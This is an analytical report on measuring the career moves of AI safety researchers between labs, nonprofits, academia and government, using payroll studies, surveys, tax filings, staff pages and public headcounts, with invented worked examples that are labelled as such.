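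The study also covers only the United States, while DeepMind, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute are based in London. The rise to 68% ended in 2019, before Anthropic existed. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, founded in 2015, was old enough to meet the 20-year threshold, so the companies that hired most of the young academics in these data were not the labs that safety researchers usually join.

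### Accepted and rejected authors

*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) covers more people and more countries, but its records are weaker. The researchers matched people who published at 89 computer science conferences between 2000 and 2023 to online career profiles by name and affiliation. Of nearly 900,000 authors, about 150,000 had a unique match that listed at least one degree and one job.

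Among AI staff with PhDs, the share working in academia three years after graduating fell from 61% to 47% between 2005 and 2020. The share at six large technology companies (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) rose from 5% to 11%, which accounts for less than half of academia's decline. Other employers, such as smaller companies, governments and nonprofits, account for the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic would be in this group.

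The most useful part of the study tests whether publishing a paper causes people to move. People with more papers are more likely to join a large company, but that may be because they are better researchers or keener on industry. To separate these explanations, Miserocchi and colleagues used data from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that publishes all submissions, including rejected ones, with referees' scores and decisions. They followed about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper between 2017 and 2020, and compared those whose papers were accepted with those whose papers weren't.

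Accepted authors already had better scores than rejected authors, were slightly younger and were more likely to work in academia. Miserocchi and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the rejected authors who most resembled the accepted ones in scores, demographics and job history. They then compared how much the share working at the six companies rose in each group after the conference. Acceptance increased the chance of moving to one of the companies by 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two. Without the weighting, the estimate was 2.4 points.

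This is the comparison group that BlueDot's study of its own course lacked, and it makes the result much more convincing than a placement rate. The result still depends on the assumption that groups who look similar on paper would have had similar careers without the decision, and referees' scores can't capture everything an employer notices. An error in the other direction is also likely. Authors often send a rejected paper to another conference, so some of the comparison group would have published the same work a few months later, which would make the measured effect of publishing too small.

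The effect was largest among students and postdocs, the people that AI safety fellowships mostly recruit. Acceptance moved men towards the large companies but women towards permanent academic posts. Like the payroll study, this one found that people published less after they left. Five years after the move, people who had joined one of the six companies were publishing about 57% fewer papers than those who had taken tenure-track jobs.

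A fellowship that helps its participants publish may therefore also help large companies find them. If the ICLR result applied to safety fellows and each of 100 participants had a paper accepted, about five more of them would join such companies within two or three years. That is a modest number, and the six companies are a poor proxy for the labs that hire safety staff. But if a programme counts publications as a success and also wants to supply independent organisations, those two aims may conflict slightly.

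### Safety researchers who publish elsewhere

Both studies identify people through academic papers, but much AI safety work is never published that way. McAleese estimates that almost half of the field works on policy, governance or advocacy. Technical researchers often publish in forum posts, on company websites or in evaluators' reports on new models.

By a rough calculation, the dataset of Miserocchi and colleagues, which includes about one in six conference authors, would contain few AI safety researchers. If half of the roughly 600 technical safety staff had written a paper for one of the 89 conferences, and one in six of them were matched, the dataset would contain about 50. If a tenth of those changed sector in a year, there would be five moves to analyse.

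The payroll study's rule has a different weakness. A physicist who retrained in AI safety and wrote two papers on it after ten on physics would still count as a physicist. The rule would find an established machine-learning professor who turned to safety late in life, but would not distinguish the professor's safety work from their other work.

The people who remained would also be a biased sample. If publishing makes a move to a large company more likely, as the ICLR comparison suggests, then published safety researchers are probably more likely to join companies than those who write policy briefs or forum posts. A table of only their moves would therefore overstate how often safety researchers in general move to labs.

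Someone compiling the data could start from a list of names, such as the alumni datasets that Clay and others have built by hand, and match those people to career profiles or payroll records, rather than search millions of records for safety researchers. They would also have to sort the employers by hand into labs, independent organisations, universities and governments. This would be tedious but feasible for a few thousand people, and the payroll records would include those who had left the field and stopped mentioning it on LinkedIn.

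## Surveys and interviews with researchers and employers

Payroll records could show that a researcher left a nonprofit for a lab, but not why they left or whether the nonprofit tried to keep them. The obvious way to find out is to ask. Several organisations have interviewed employers or surveyed people who work on AI safety, but they asked mostly about hiring needs, opinions and plans, and very little about where people used to work.

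### What employers told MATS

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders. John Teichman conducted them all and wrote up the results. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and they included frontier labs, nonprofits, for-profit safety companies, think tanks, government bodies and funders. Most of the interviews were about technical work. MATS describes the write-up as a "synthesis of interview impressions" and doesn't say how many interviewees held each view. It published the topics (talent needs, obstacles to hiring and gaps in candidates' skills) but no list of questions.

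Senior researchers who could supervise others were the hardest people to find. Plenty of junior researchers wanted to enter the field, but one senior researcher can mentor only a few of them before the quality of the work drops. Even organisations with money therefore couldn't take on more. Employers looked instead for people who could choose their own research direction and work with little supervision. They relied above all on recommendations from trusted colleagues who had worked with the candidate. In policy work, they struggled to find people with direct experience of government.

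Interviewees at the frontier labs described two kinds of safety job. Researchers try out new ideas, while implementation staff build the successful ones into products without making the model worse at tasks such as coding. Labs fill the implementation jobs largely from their own engineers. These transfers enlarge a lab's safety team without taking staff from other employers, so a team's growth is weak evidence that the lab is hiring from nonprofits.

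MATS does not report whether independent organisations lose candidates or staff to the labs. This omission tells us little, because a hiring manager can describe a shortage of senior researchers without mentioning where the last few went. We would expect such a shortage if the labs were hiring senior people away, but fast growth alone would also cause it. By McAleese's rounded figures, the technical field grew from 300 people in 2022 to 600 in 2025. Even if nobody had left, only half of the 600 would have had three years' experience in the field. If 15% had left every year, the share would have been about 31%. Experienced people would have been scarce in both cases.

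### How MATS's own role may affect the answers

MATS supplies candidates to the employers it interviewed. *Program Manager*, a MATS job advertisement, lists among the duties making connections with hiring managers and grantmakers who can describe what talent they need. The 23 interviewees were therefore probably people MATS already knew or could easily reach. An employer who had hired a MATS alumnus, regretted it and lost touch would be less likely to be included.

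The relationship could also affect what interviewees said. An employer who hopes to hire from the next MATS cohort has a reason to describe needs that MATS can meet. The head of a nonprofit that had lost a MATS alumnus to Anthropic might not complain about it to a programme that counts both jobs as successes. MATS also benefits from the conclusion that fellowships are crucial to hiring, and it ended its account of the interviews by inviting donations.

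Some answers were less convenient for MATS, which makes them more believable. Employers said that three-month fellowships were often too short to tell independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. The shortage of senior staff is also awkward for a programme that mainly trains newcomers. Some employers suggested four-week work trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many candidates but produce less research. If such trials became common, counts of career moves would have to exclude them, or the data could show several people arriving and leaving within a month alongside one lasting hire.

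An earlier round of interviews gives a better idea of how labs and nonprofits compete for staff. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), written for MATS by yams (a forum username), Jones and colleagues, describes 31 anonymous interviews from the winter and spring of 2024 with people including senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. The paper sorts researchers into "iterators", who run experiments quickly, "connectors", who develop new ideas that link theory and experiment, and "amplifiers", who are best at managing people and projects.

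Both frontier lab safety teams and independent organisations with fewer than ten staff most wanted iterators, while independent organisations with 10 to 30 staff had a greater need for amplifiers. The labs wanted iterators with a lot of experience and a strong background in machine learning, but the small organisations would accept people with less. This suggests that a researcher could move from a nonprofit to a lab after, say, two years of gaining experience at a small organisation. That is an inference from what employers wanted, however, as yams and colleagues did not count people who had taken this route.

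### Surveys of people in the field

The largest survey of alignment researchers comes from AE Studio, a company that does alignment research itself. In early 2024 it surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, almost all recruited through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. Respondents gave their role and how long they had been in the field, and could choose to name their current organisation. About 40% had been involved for two years or more, and 18% were leading an alignment organisation or helping to lead one.

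Respondents named organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Redwood Research, METR and FAR.AI. Google DeepMind is missing, although it has one of the largest safety teams, perhaps because nobody there took part or because those who did preferred not to name their employer. Naming an employer was optional, so the data can't reliably show the split between labs and nonprofits, let alone movement between them. The survey was also anonymous, according to AE Studio's invitation post, *Survey for alignment researchers!*, so AE Studio couldn't easily question the same people again two years later.

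Surveys of leaders are smaller. In 2023 Justen, Base and Li of the Centre for Effective Altruism sent a questionnaire to 54 AI safety experts at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind, Redwood Research and GovAI. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, has brought many people into AI safety. Nineteen of the 54 replied (35%). Eleven worked on technical safety and eleven on governance, with three doing both. Respondents most wanted more information security experts to enter the field. Justen and colleagues warned that the answers reflected the views of experts well known to the centre's staff. They asked what kind of work respondents did, but reported nothing about their earlier jobs.

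In 2024 the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 people at the Meta Coordination Forum, an invitation-only meeting of leaders in effective altruism, and seven people from other organisations. Many of them worked on causes other than AI. Rethink Priorities asked how much money would compensate an organisation for leaving a post unfilled. The average was about $272,000 for a junior post and $1.45 million for a senior one. Respondents had half an hour for the whole survey and some found these questions too hard, so the amounts are very rough.

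Earlier surveys in the same series asked about losing an existing employee. On average, respondents put the loss at more than $1 million for a junior employee and $7 million for a senior one. But they had to imagine that the employee could not work for anyone else for three years, which excludes the relevant case of someone leaving a nonprofit and continuing safety work at a lab.

Respondents thought that a person like their typical junior hire would be worth about $2 million to the whole community over a lifetime, far more than the value of filling the post. Rethink Priorities notes that this gap would be small or zero if employers expected their hires to move to less valuable jobs or leave the community. So the employers apparently expected their hires to go on to do valuable work, but it is unknown where they expected that work to happen.

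Surveys of the wider effective altruism community have estimated how long people stay involved. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* compares the groups who joined in different years across several rounds of the survey, and puts retention at about 60% after four to five years. Matching respondents by email address gives only about 16%. A third estimate of about 74% is based on members of Giving What We Can, who pledge to donate part of their income, but it extrapolates from a single year. These figures measure involvement in effective altruism, which someone could leave while continuing to work on AI safety.

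The three estimates still show how hard it is to measure retention with surveys. Matching people by email address underestimates retention because it loses everyone who changes address. This would be a particular problem for career data, because people who gave a work address would disappear from the records when they changed jobs. Comparing groups by the year they joined can overestimate retention. Suppose 100 people who joined in 2014 answered that year's survey, and 60 people who joined in 2014 answered in 2018. Retention would appear to be 60%, but if 20 of those 60 had missed the first survey, only 40 of the original 100 remained. Rethink Priorities points out this flaw, and also that people who are still active in the movement may not fill in the survey.

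The table includes one more set of interviews, described below.

| Source and date | People | How they were recruited | What it records about careers | Previous employer reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, late 2025 | 23 | Organisations MATS selected | Roles that are hard to fill | No |
| yams and colleagues, early 2024 | 31 | Key figures in the field | Kinds of researcher wanted, by type of employer | No |
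| AE Studio, early 2024 | About 125 | Forum posts | Current employer (optional), role, time in the field | No |
| Justen and colleagues, 2023 | 19 of 54 | Invitations to known experts | Type of work | No |
| Rethink Priorities, 2024 | 25, plus 7 elsewhere | Attendees of a leaders' meeting | Value of hires | No |
| Rethink Priorities, 2018 | Several survey rounds | Open survey, widely distributed | Year of joining effective altruism | No |
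| *New talent is coming to AI safety* | 25 | Mostly readers of an earlier article | Earlier profession, reasons for entering the field | Profession only |

### Reasons, plans and actual moves

*New talent is coming to AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the fullest account of why people try to enter the field. Of its 25 interviewees, 18 were experienced professionals trying to move into AI safety from technology, law, government and other areas, and seven were leaders of organisations or people who help organisations recruit. The career changers cited catastrophic risk, a wish to use their experience on problems that matter, and a sense of responsibility that had grown with parenthood or with working close to the technology. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs. Some interviewees also thought job losses in government, nonprofits and big technology companies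 had added to the number of people looking for this kind of work.

Seven of the 18 interviewees reached a point where they felt they couldn't keep trying to move into AI safety, some because of money and others because they couldn't tell whether they had any chance. One senior candidate went through eight stages of selection over eight months for a job managing a small team. A reader with a long career in American public health said several people had told her that former government employees were too "rigid and rule-bound" for AI safety. Five interviewees had started independent projects instead, which a dataset of staff jobs would probably miss. The interviews didn't separate people who had already found work in the field from those still looking, so the seven can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

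These are reasons for entering the field. None of the surveys or interviews asked a group of researchers why they had left an independent organisation for a lab, or the reverse. Plausible reasons include higher pay, access to the most capable models, the chance to influence a lab from inside, a grant running out and a manager leaving.

Stated plans are a poor substitute for data on moves because a move also needs an employer to agree, as the MATS extension scholars who had hoped for lab jobs discovered. Plans can also change, as those of some BlueDot applicants apparently did, and people may receive unexpected offers. Some people may also hide their plans. For example, a fellow paid by a safety charity has an obvious reason not to say, on a form the charity will read, that they plan to build more powerful models.

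### Asking about the employer two years earlier

These surveys would be much more useful if they also asked, "Who was your main employer two years ago?" Together with the current employer, the answer would place each respondent in one cell of a transition table. People are more likely to report a past employer correctly than to predict a future one, though some would get the date wrong by a few months. No survey described here reports asking this question, and neither did the MATS alumni survey, whose low response rate would have left wide bounds on any estimate even if it had.

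The question would still miss people who have left the field, because hardly any of them would see a survey posted on LessWrong. In the invented transition table, 150 of the 200 people who began the year at independent organisations stayed in the sector, 38 moved to other safety jobs and 12 left the field. A survey that asked everyone still in the field about their employer a year earlier would reach only 188 of the 200. Retention in the sector would appear to be 80% instead of 75%, and retention in the field would always appear to be 100%, because the survey excludes everyone who left.

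However, the survey would measure the net flow between sectors correctly. All 24 people who moved from independent organisations to labs are still in the field, as are the six who moved the other way, so it would show a net loss of 18 for independent organisations. This is half of what the funders and nonprofits want to know, and it wouldn't require tracing anyone who had left the field.

The result depends on lab staff replying at the same rate as everyone else. If only half of them replied, the survey would record 12 moves to the labs but still all six moves from them, and the measured net loss would fall from 18 to six. If a quarter replied, it would fall to zero. A compiler could correct for this by giving more weight to replies from sectors with lower response rates, but that requires a headcount for each sector. If 55 lab safety staff replied and six of them had come from independent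 organisations, those six would represent 12 people using McAleese's estimate of 110 lab staff, or about 41 using the Glass.ai count of 373.

The sample would also need to be large. Only about 50 of the 125 respondents to AE Studio's survey had been in the field for two years. If 30 of them had been at independent organisations two years earlier and six had since moved to labs, the measured rate would be 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 39%. Estimating it to within about eight points would take roughly 100 people who had been at independent organisations, which means about 420 respondents in total if the proportions stayed the same. That is more than a third of McAleese's estimate for the whole field.

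To include people who have left independent organisations, a surveyor would have to start from a list of those who worked there two years ago and contact all of them, including those who no longer read the forums. Some would not reply, but the surveyor would know how many were missing, which is not possible with an open survey.

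## Staff lists, filings and reported moves at independent organisations

It is fairly easy to find out who worked at an independent organisation two years ago. Many organisations name their staff on their websites, the Internet Archive keeps old copies of those pages, and nonprofits and companies have to report some staffing figures to the state. But no independent safety organisation seems to publish its staff retention rate, so there is nothing to compare with the two-year rates of 64% to 80% that SignalFire calculated for frontier labs.

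Among independent organisations, GovAI comes closest to publishing data on career moves. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a new database of what people did after its training programmes, and reports that about 60% of its fellows were in a longer-term AI governance job a year after their fellowship. Some of the other 40% moved to other kinds of AI safety work, so the share still in the field is higher than 60%. GovAI published headcounts for its own staff but no retention rate.

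### Three kinds of record

Most US nonprofits file a tax return, Form 990, every year. The first page has a line for the "total number of individuals employed in calendar year 2024", as in the 2024 return of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2025). This total covers everyone on the payroll at any time in the year, so an employee who left in February and their replacement count as two. The form also names officers, directors and some of the best-paid staff.

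UK companies report their number of employees as a monthly average, so someone who stays for half the year counts as half a person. A staff page lists the names of staff on a particular day, and comparing two copies made a year apart shows who has left.

Staff lists, filings and reported moves can give very different impressions of the same organisation. In the invented examples below, an organisation's website lists 40 staff at both the start and the end of the year.

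| What happened during the year | Everyone employed (US filing) | Average staff (UK accounts) | Names on the staff page at both dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody joined or left | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Twelve staff left and twelve others replaced them at once | 52 | 40 | 28 |
| Nobody left, and twelve fellows came for three months | 52 | 43 | 40 |

The average in UK filings is the same whether the organisation lost nobody or 30% of its staff, and a summer fellowship gives the same total in US filings as that loss. Only the staff pages give the retention rate, which is 70% (28 of 40) when twelve people leave. Like other yearly snapshots, though, they miss short stays such as the fellows'.

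A US filing becomes more useful with a headcount for the last day of the year:

*leavers during the year = everyone employed during the year − staff on the last day*

This gives 52 − 40 = 12 for the organisation that replaced twelve people, and also 12 for the organisation with the summer fellows, so a compiler would need to know how many people were on short contracts.

The share of staff who leave each year also gives a rough estimate of how long people stay. If 30% leave every year, and newcomers are as likely to leave as veterans, the average stay is 1 ÷ 0.3, or a little over three years. The average tenure of current staff is a poor estimate, because it falls whenever an organisation hires quickly, even if nobody leaves.

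### Figures for individual organisations

The table gives the figures available for four organisations. The METR and Redwood Research figures come from ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* and *Redwood Research Group Inc*, which reproduce data from tax returns, and from METR's staff page. The data sites Intellispect and Siviq supply Redwood's headcount and FAR.AI's spending.

| Organisation | Record | Figure | Main limitation |
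|---|---|---|---|
| METR | US filing, 2024 | $4.1 million in pay; 11 paid staff named | First filing under its own name |
| METR | Staff page, 2026 | 25 technical and 7 operations staff | Leadership and policy staff in separate groups |
| Redwood Research | US filing, 2022 | 38 people employed | Includes staff of the Constellation co-working space |
| Redwood Research | US filings, 2022 to 2024 | Pay fell from $5.1 million to $0.7 million | Excludes contractors |
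| FAR.AI | US filings, 2023 and 2024 | Spending rose from $2.8 million to $8.6 million | Spending is not a headcount |
| GovAI | Annual report, 2025 | 40 full-time staff, up from about 30 | Includes one-year visiting posts |

Intellispect lists Redwood as employing 38 people "as of 12/2022", but the figure on the form covers everyone employed during the year, so the December number was probably lower. The filing names nine of the 38, each of whom earned at least $212,000. The other 29 earned about $88,000 on average, which would make sense if many worked in operations or stayed for only part of the year.

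Redwood's filings also contain the best direct evidence of how long people stay at an independent organisation, because they give a leaving month for some staff. The 2022 filing lists five technical staff. In the 2023 filing, one of the five appears without a leaving date, two left in June and July, and two are missing. The missing two had almost certainly left, because each earned more than $260,000 in 2022, which would have put them near the top of the 2023 list if they had stayed all year. That leaves one of the five at Redwood after a year.

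This is far below the labs' two-year rates, but it covers five well-paid people at one shrinking organisation. Contributions to Redwood fell from $9.4 million in 2023 to under $10,000 in 2024, and the filings don't show whether people resigned or lost their jobs. METR's 2024 filing lists one of those who left, and another of the five was still at Redwood, so at least two (40%) were at independent organisations that year. The one who had stayed at Redwood was on METR's staff page by 2026.

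The fall in Redwood's pay bill overstates how many people left. In 2022 Redwood ran Constellation, and by 2023 a related organisation was paying part of the salaries of three managers, so some staff probably moved there with their jobs. In 2024 three people received almost all of Redwood's pay, but the organisation spent $2.9 million in total. It may have used contractors or people on another organisation's payroll, whom a count of employees would miss.

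METR's first filing has a similar problem. METR began inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, according to ChanaMessinger's *METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research)*. Six of the 11 paid staff listed in METR's 2024 filing also received pay from a related organisation, presumably the centre. A dataset that treated the two as separate employers would record six moves, though these people had probably kept the same jobs. The 11 received about $2.1 million of METR's $4.1 million pay bill. The rest would pay for about 13 more people at $150,000 each, so METR may have had the equivalent of about 24 employees, but this estimate depends on the assumed salary.

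Even without a tax return, GovAI's report gives enough information to estimate how many staff left in 2025. It names about 27 people who joined in 2025 or shortly afterwards, and the number of staff rose by about ten, which implies that about 17 left. But up to five of the 27 may be among the six people who GovAI says joined in January 2026. If five are, about 22 people joined in 2025 and about 12 left. The range of 12 to 17 is 40% to 57% of the roughly 30 staff at the start of the year. The estimate would be lower if some of the new staff were part-time, because the headcounts cover only full-time staff.

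This leaving rate looks very high partly because many of the posts were temporary. GovAI supported 15 research scholars in 2025 in one-year visiting posts, and a scholar leaving when the post ends is not a sign of a retention problem. Three former scholars got more permanent jobs at GovAI. Others went to the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (an independent think tank) and Microsoft, but GovAI doesn't give numbers for each. A useful retention rate would exclude the scholars or report them separately.

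GovAI's fellowship shows how much short-term staff could distort the headcount in a US filing. GovAI hosted 81 seasonal fellows in 2025, for three months each, and includes payroll for fellows in its staff costs. If it had employed everyone through one American organisation, its filing would have shown about 138 people (30 already there, 27 new staff and 81 fellows), though it ended the year with 40 staff. Someone who subtracted 40 from 138 would wrongly conclude that 98 staff had left.

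No single official record covers all of GovAI's staff. It consists of an American organisation and a British subsidiary, according to GovAI's *Privacy Policy* (2026), and the two countries measure staffing differently. The British company dates only from August 2024, and its first accounts run to the end of 2025, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for CENTRE FOR THE GOVERNANCE OF AI (15883729)*. FAR.AI's records are also short. Its *We are committed to transparency* provides returns for 2022 to 2024, but another charity housed the project for most of 2022.

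### Comparing names

Comparing names avoids many of these problems but creates others. METR's 2024 filing lists six technical staff. Only one of their surnames appears among the technical staff on its 2026 page, with a different first name, so a search for exact matches would find none. It would also count anyone who had moved into METR's leadership group as having left. An older copy of the staff page would be a better starting list than the filing, which favours the best-paid.

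Staff pages can make people seem to stay at an organisation longer than they do. GovAI's team page includes affiliates, one of them a former director who now works at Google DeepMind. Counting everyone on the page as an employee would miss that move, one of the clearest from an independent organisation to a lab. GovAI also seconds some staff to the British government and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and they may remain on the page while working there.

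Company names can be just as misleading. CorpSignals, a site that summarises UK company records, has a page titled *Apollo Research Ltd* that describes the AI evaluator Apollo Research but shows one employee and a virtual address. These details probably belong to a different company, because Hunt UK Visa Sponsors, a jobs site, lists the evaluator as "Apollo Research AI Ltd". The one-employee figure is therefore no guide to the evaluator's headcount.

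A compiler could avoid most of these errors by reading each page by hand and separating permanent staff, visitors and affiliates before comparing names. Retention rates for small organisations would still be imprecise. If an organisation has 30 staff and three-quarters of them are still there a year later, chance alone could shift the rate by about 15 percentage points in either direction. Pooling six organisations of that size would give 180 staff and reduce the margin to about six points.

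The same lists could also show the net flow to the labs if the compiler looked up the next employer of everyone removed from a page and the previous employer of everyone added. The employers' accounts that MATS published do not include these figures.

### Moves that somebody reported

Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, has a machine-assembled table of 105 job changes by 80 people, with a warning about its accuracy. In the table, Anthropic gains 17 people and loses none, while MIRI gains none and loses four. These figures aren't strong evidence that researchers are moving from nonprofits to labs, because a list of prominent people would look much like this even if few researchers made that move.

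Suppose that 100 people leave independent organisations in a year and 20 of them join frontier labs. If a list includes half of those who join labs but only a tenth of the others, it will contain ten lab moves and eight other moves:

*share on the list = 10 ÷ (10 + 8) = 56%*

The true share is 20%. People at famous companies are more likely to give interviews, appear in the news and have biographies online, so their earlier jobs are easier to trace. Someone who leaves a nonprofit to teach mathematics, or leaves Anthropic to do nothing in particular, is much less likely to be on the list. Some people may be prominent only because they joined Anthropic, and a list of such people would show arrivals there.

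The zeros are also implausible as counts of everyone who moved. MIRI had presumably hired the four people before they left, so a table with no arrivals must omit their hiring. If all 17 people who joined Anthropic had done so at least two years earlier and were typical of its recruits, SignalFire's 80% retention rate would imply three or four departures, with only about a 2% chance of none. Keenable's *OpenAI and Meta account for half of the identified frontier-lab researcher moves* (2026) includes one person who left Anthropic for Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up, and one who left for OpenAI.

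That page is one of three automated reports from Keenable, a service that searches the web and writes up the results at a user's request. All three count moves between frontier labs from January 2025 to late August 2026. One finds 21, Keenable's *Meta drained OpenAI in 2025* (2026) finds 27, and Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026) finds 41. The search that found 21 ended on 24 August and the other two ended on 28 August, but four extra days can't explain the gap.

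Most of the difference comes from Meta's hiring drive that summer. Meta is the destination in seven of the 21 moves and 24 of the 41, or 17 of the 20 extra moves. The largest count draws on about 150 entries from press coverage, and the count of 27 on about 82. A more thorough search would probably find more people who joined Meta that summer.

The reports also use different counting rules. The report with 41 moves counts a person twice if they moved twice, as two people did after leaving Thinking Machines Lab. It leaves out moves dated only by year, whereas the report with 21 keeps them. The report with 27 leaves out product executives and treats Google and Google DeepMind as one organisation. One report dates some people's moves to Meta to June 2025, while another dates the same moves to July.

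The largest count omits some moves that appear in the smaller ones. All six of its moves to OpenAI date from 2026, but the report with 21 moves has three people going from Meta to OpenAI in August 2025, and the report with 27 has another in July. Adding these four would raise the total from 41 to 45. Keenable warns that it doesn't verify the reports and that automated extraction may introduce errors. The report with 21 moves has an obvious error, as it gives the number of labs as eight although its table contains only six.

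All three reports exclude independent safety organisations, so they can't show whether those organisations are losing people to the labs. Extending the search to nonprofits probably wouldn't help much. Journalists cover Nobel laureates and chief scientists who change labs, but when a research engineer leaves a ten-person nonprofit for Anthropic, the only public record may be an updated LinkedIn profile.

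## Data on movement into and out of government

Outsiders rely on progress reports, recruitment pages, ministers' answers to parliament and press interviews for data on staff at government institutes, because the institutes don't file tax returns that name their best-paid employees. For the UK AI Security Institute, which dropped the name AI Safety Institute in February 2025, these sources include several headcounts, a pay scale and some of its leaders' career moves, but not the number of people who have left.

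### Headcounts at the UK institute

The earliest figure, 14 researchers in the second half of 2023, is for the Frontier AI Taskforce, the AI Safety Institute's predecessor. It comes from a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. The institute had hired 23 researchers by 5 February 2024, according to *AI Safety Institute*, a progress report by its chair (Hogarth, 2024), who was aiming for 50 to 60 by the end of that year. The institute's *Fourth progress report* gave a figure of over 30 on 20 May 2024.

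The AI Security Institute kept that number on its website for almost two years. In March 2026 it still claimed on one page to have recruited "over 30 technical staff", although McAleese had put the number at 50 the previous September. By June, its *About* page gave "100+ technical staff" with experience from industry, academic and nonprofit labs. The growth could have come at any time in the previous two years, because the new wording only shows when someone edited the website. If both figures were exact, the technical staff grew by about 78% a year, but both are lower limits.

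The total number of staff is also unclear. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports roughly 100 employees, who came from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The institute also has policy, operations and strategy teams, so if it had over 100 technical staff, the total must have been higher. The reporter may have mistaken the number of technical staff for the total.

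Some of the early counts also mix everyone who had joined with current staff. In May 2024 the AI Safety Institute reported having "onboarded" over 30 researchers, which would include any who had since left. The AI Security Institute's online summary of the same report describes a technical team that had grown to more than 30, which would exclude them. Its summary of the February report describes 23 "new researchers" who had arrived since October. If they were in addition to the Taskforce's 14, then 37 people had joined by February, and "over 30" three months later would be an odd description unless a few had left. If the 23 included the 14, the counts are consistent without any departures. The published figures therefore fit either no departures or about half a dozen in the institute's first year.

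None of these figures counts leavers or shows where they went. A minister's answer about the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, another technical unit in government, also gives only the net gain in staff. *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT* (Trendall, 2024) reported that the unit began with 30 employees and had the equivalent of 43 full-time staff by September 2024, against a target of 70.

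Any series on staff turnover at the AI Security Institute drawn from departmental accounts would now have a break in it, because the institute has changed departments. Computer Weekly reported in July 2026 that the new government had decided to disband the institute's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government's *AI Security Institute* page now lists it under the Cabinet Office. Staff who kept the same jobs could appear as leavers in one department's accounts and as joiners in the other's, as METR's staff could when it separated from the Alignment Research Center. A freedom of information request for the number of people who joined and left the institute each year, by type of contract, would avoid this problem, though departments often withhold very small numbers to protect individuals.

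### Pay and the "tour of duty"

The AI Security Institute pays technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000. Tech Nation's job listing *Cyber Security researcher* divides the top package into a base salary of £68,770 and a "technical talent allowance" of £76,230. The base salary is the same at the top two levels. The institute's *Careers* page puts the pension contribution at 28.97% of base salary, which at the top of the scale is about £19,900 a year, or 14% of total pay.

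The £145,000 ceiling applies to most staff, but the New York Times reports that senior leaders can earn more. The AI Security Institute offered to consider a higher salary in its *Research Director* advertisement.

Many staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work in government, according to The New York Times, and some called it a "tour of duty". The newspaper doesn't say how many. Someone who left a $2 million package for the top of the government pay scale, about $195,000, would have taken a pay cut of roughly 90%. These people knew about the pay when they accepted, so they are probably less sensitive to it than the colleagues who stayed behind, and the pay cut doesn't mean they must soon go back to the labs.

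Other rules may have more influence on how long people stay. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the institute, said that rigid promotion structures can frustrate staff and that slow security clearance can keep experts without a long history of UK residence from sharing what they know in classified settings. The institute can hire technical staff of almost any nationality, but the two lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years' recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher who moved from California on a two-year contract would usually not qualify for the lower levels until about the time the contract ended. Not every job needs clearance, so this affects only some recruits.

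### Retention when contracts have an end date

In the summer of 2024 the AI Safety Institute advertised for a research scientist to work at least four days a week on a temporary contract, loan or secondment of 12 to 24 months. A professor could have taken the job and kept a university post for the fifth day, and the study of faculty mobility would not have counted this as a move.

The three types of contract also lead to different entries in a dataset. A civil servant on loan returns to another department, leaving the institute but not government. A secondee still has a formal employer elsewhere, so a compiler who treated secondees as the Bureau of Labor Statistics treats contractors would list a researcher seconded from a university under the university throughout the secondment.

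When a job has an end date, a retention rate combines two separate events:

*share still there after the first term = (share who complete the term) × (share of those who then stay on)*

If 100 people start on 24-month contracts, 90 complete them and 40% of those 90 accept an extension, the two-year retention rate is 90% the day before the contracts end and 36% the next day. SignalFire found rates of 64% to 80% at frontier labs. A lab that kept only 36% of its permanent recruits for two years would have a serious problem, but at the institute the same rate could mean that nearly everyone completed their contract and fewer than half wanted, or were offered, another term.

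The two shares are therefore more useful when reported separately. A low completion rate would suggest that people were unhappy or that other employers had hired them away. A low extension rate could mean the same, but it could also mean that the institute had no money for a second term or that the "tour of duty" had worked as planned.

Short contracts also require frequent hiring. If all the institute's technical staff had contracts like the one advertised in 2024 and left when they ended, they would stay for about 18 months on average. An institute with 100 such staff would need to recruit about 67 people a year to stay the same size, so it could regularly announce new staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind without growing.

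That is an extreme case, because some staff have stayed longer and some posts may be permanent. A job board listed the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist, Open Source Technical Safeguards* post as permanent, although job boards sometimes fill in that field automatically. If the institute has moved from temporary to permanent contracts, a retention rate that pooled its 2024 and 2026 recruits would combine the two.

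### The American centre and placement fellowships

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation will receive about $10 million this year, The New York Times reports, while the UK institute has £66 million per financial year, roughly nine times as much at the newspaper's exchange rate. Budgets are only a rough guide to staff numbers. At $250,000 per person, including overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people if the centre spent nothing on computing or contracts. The centre could have more staff if other agencies or outside programmes paid some of them.

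The British and American institutes have also agreed to exchange staff, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. The UK institute announced secondment routes with its Canadian counterpart in 2024. Someone on exchange could appear on two institutes' staff lists at once. A transition table would count them as staying in government, but a dataset organised by employer could record two moves, one out and one back.

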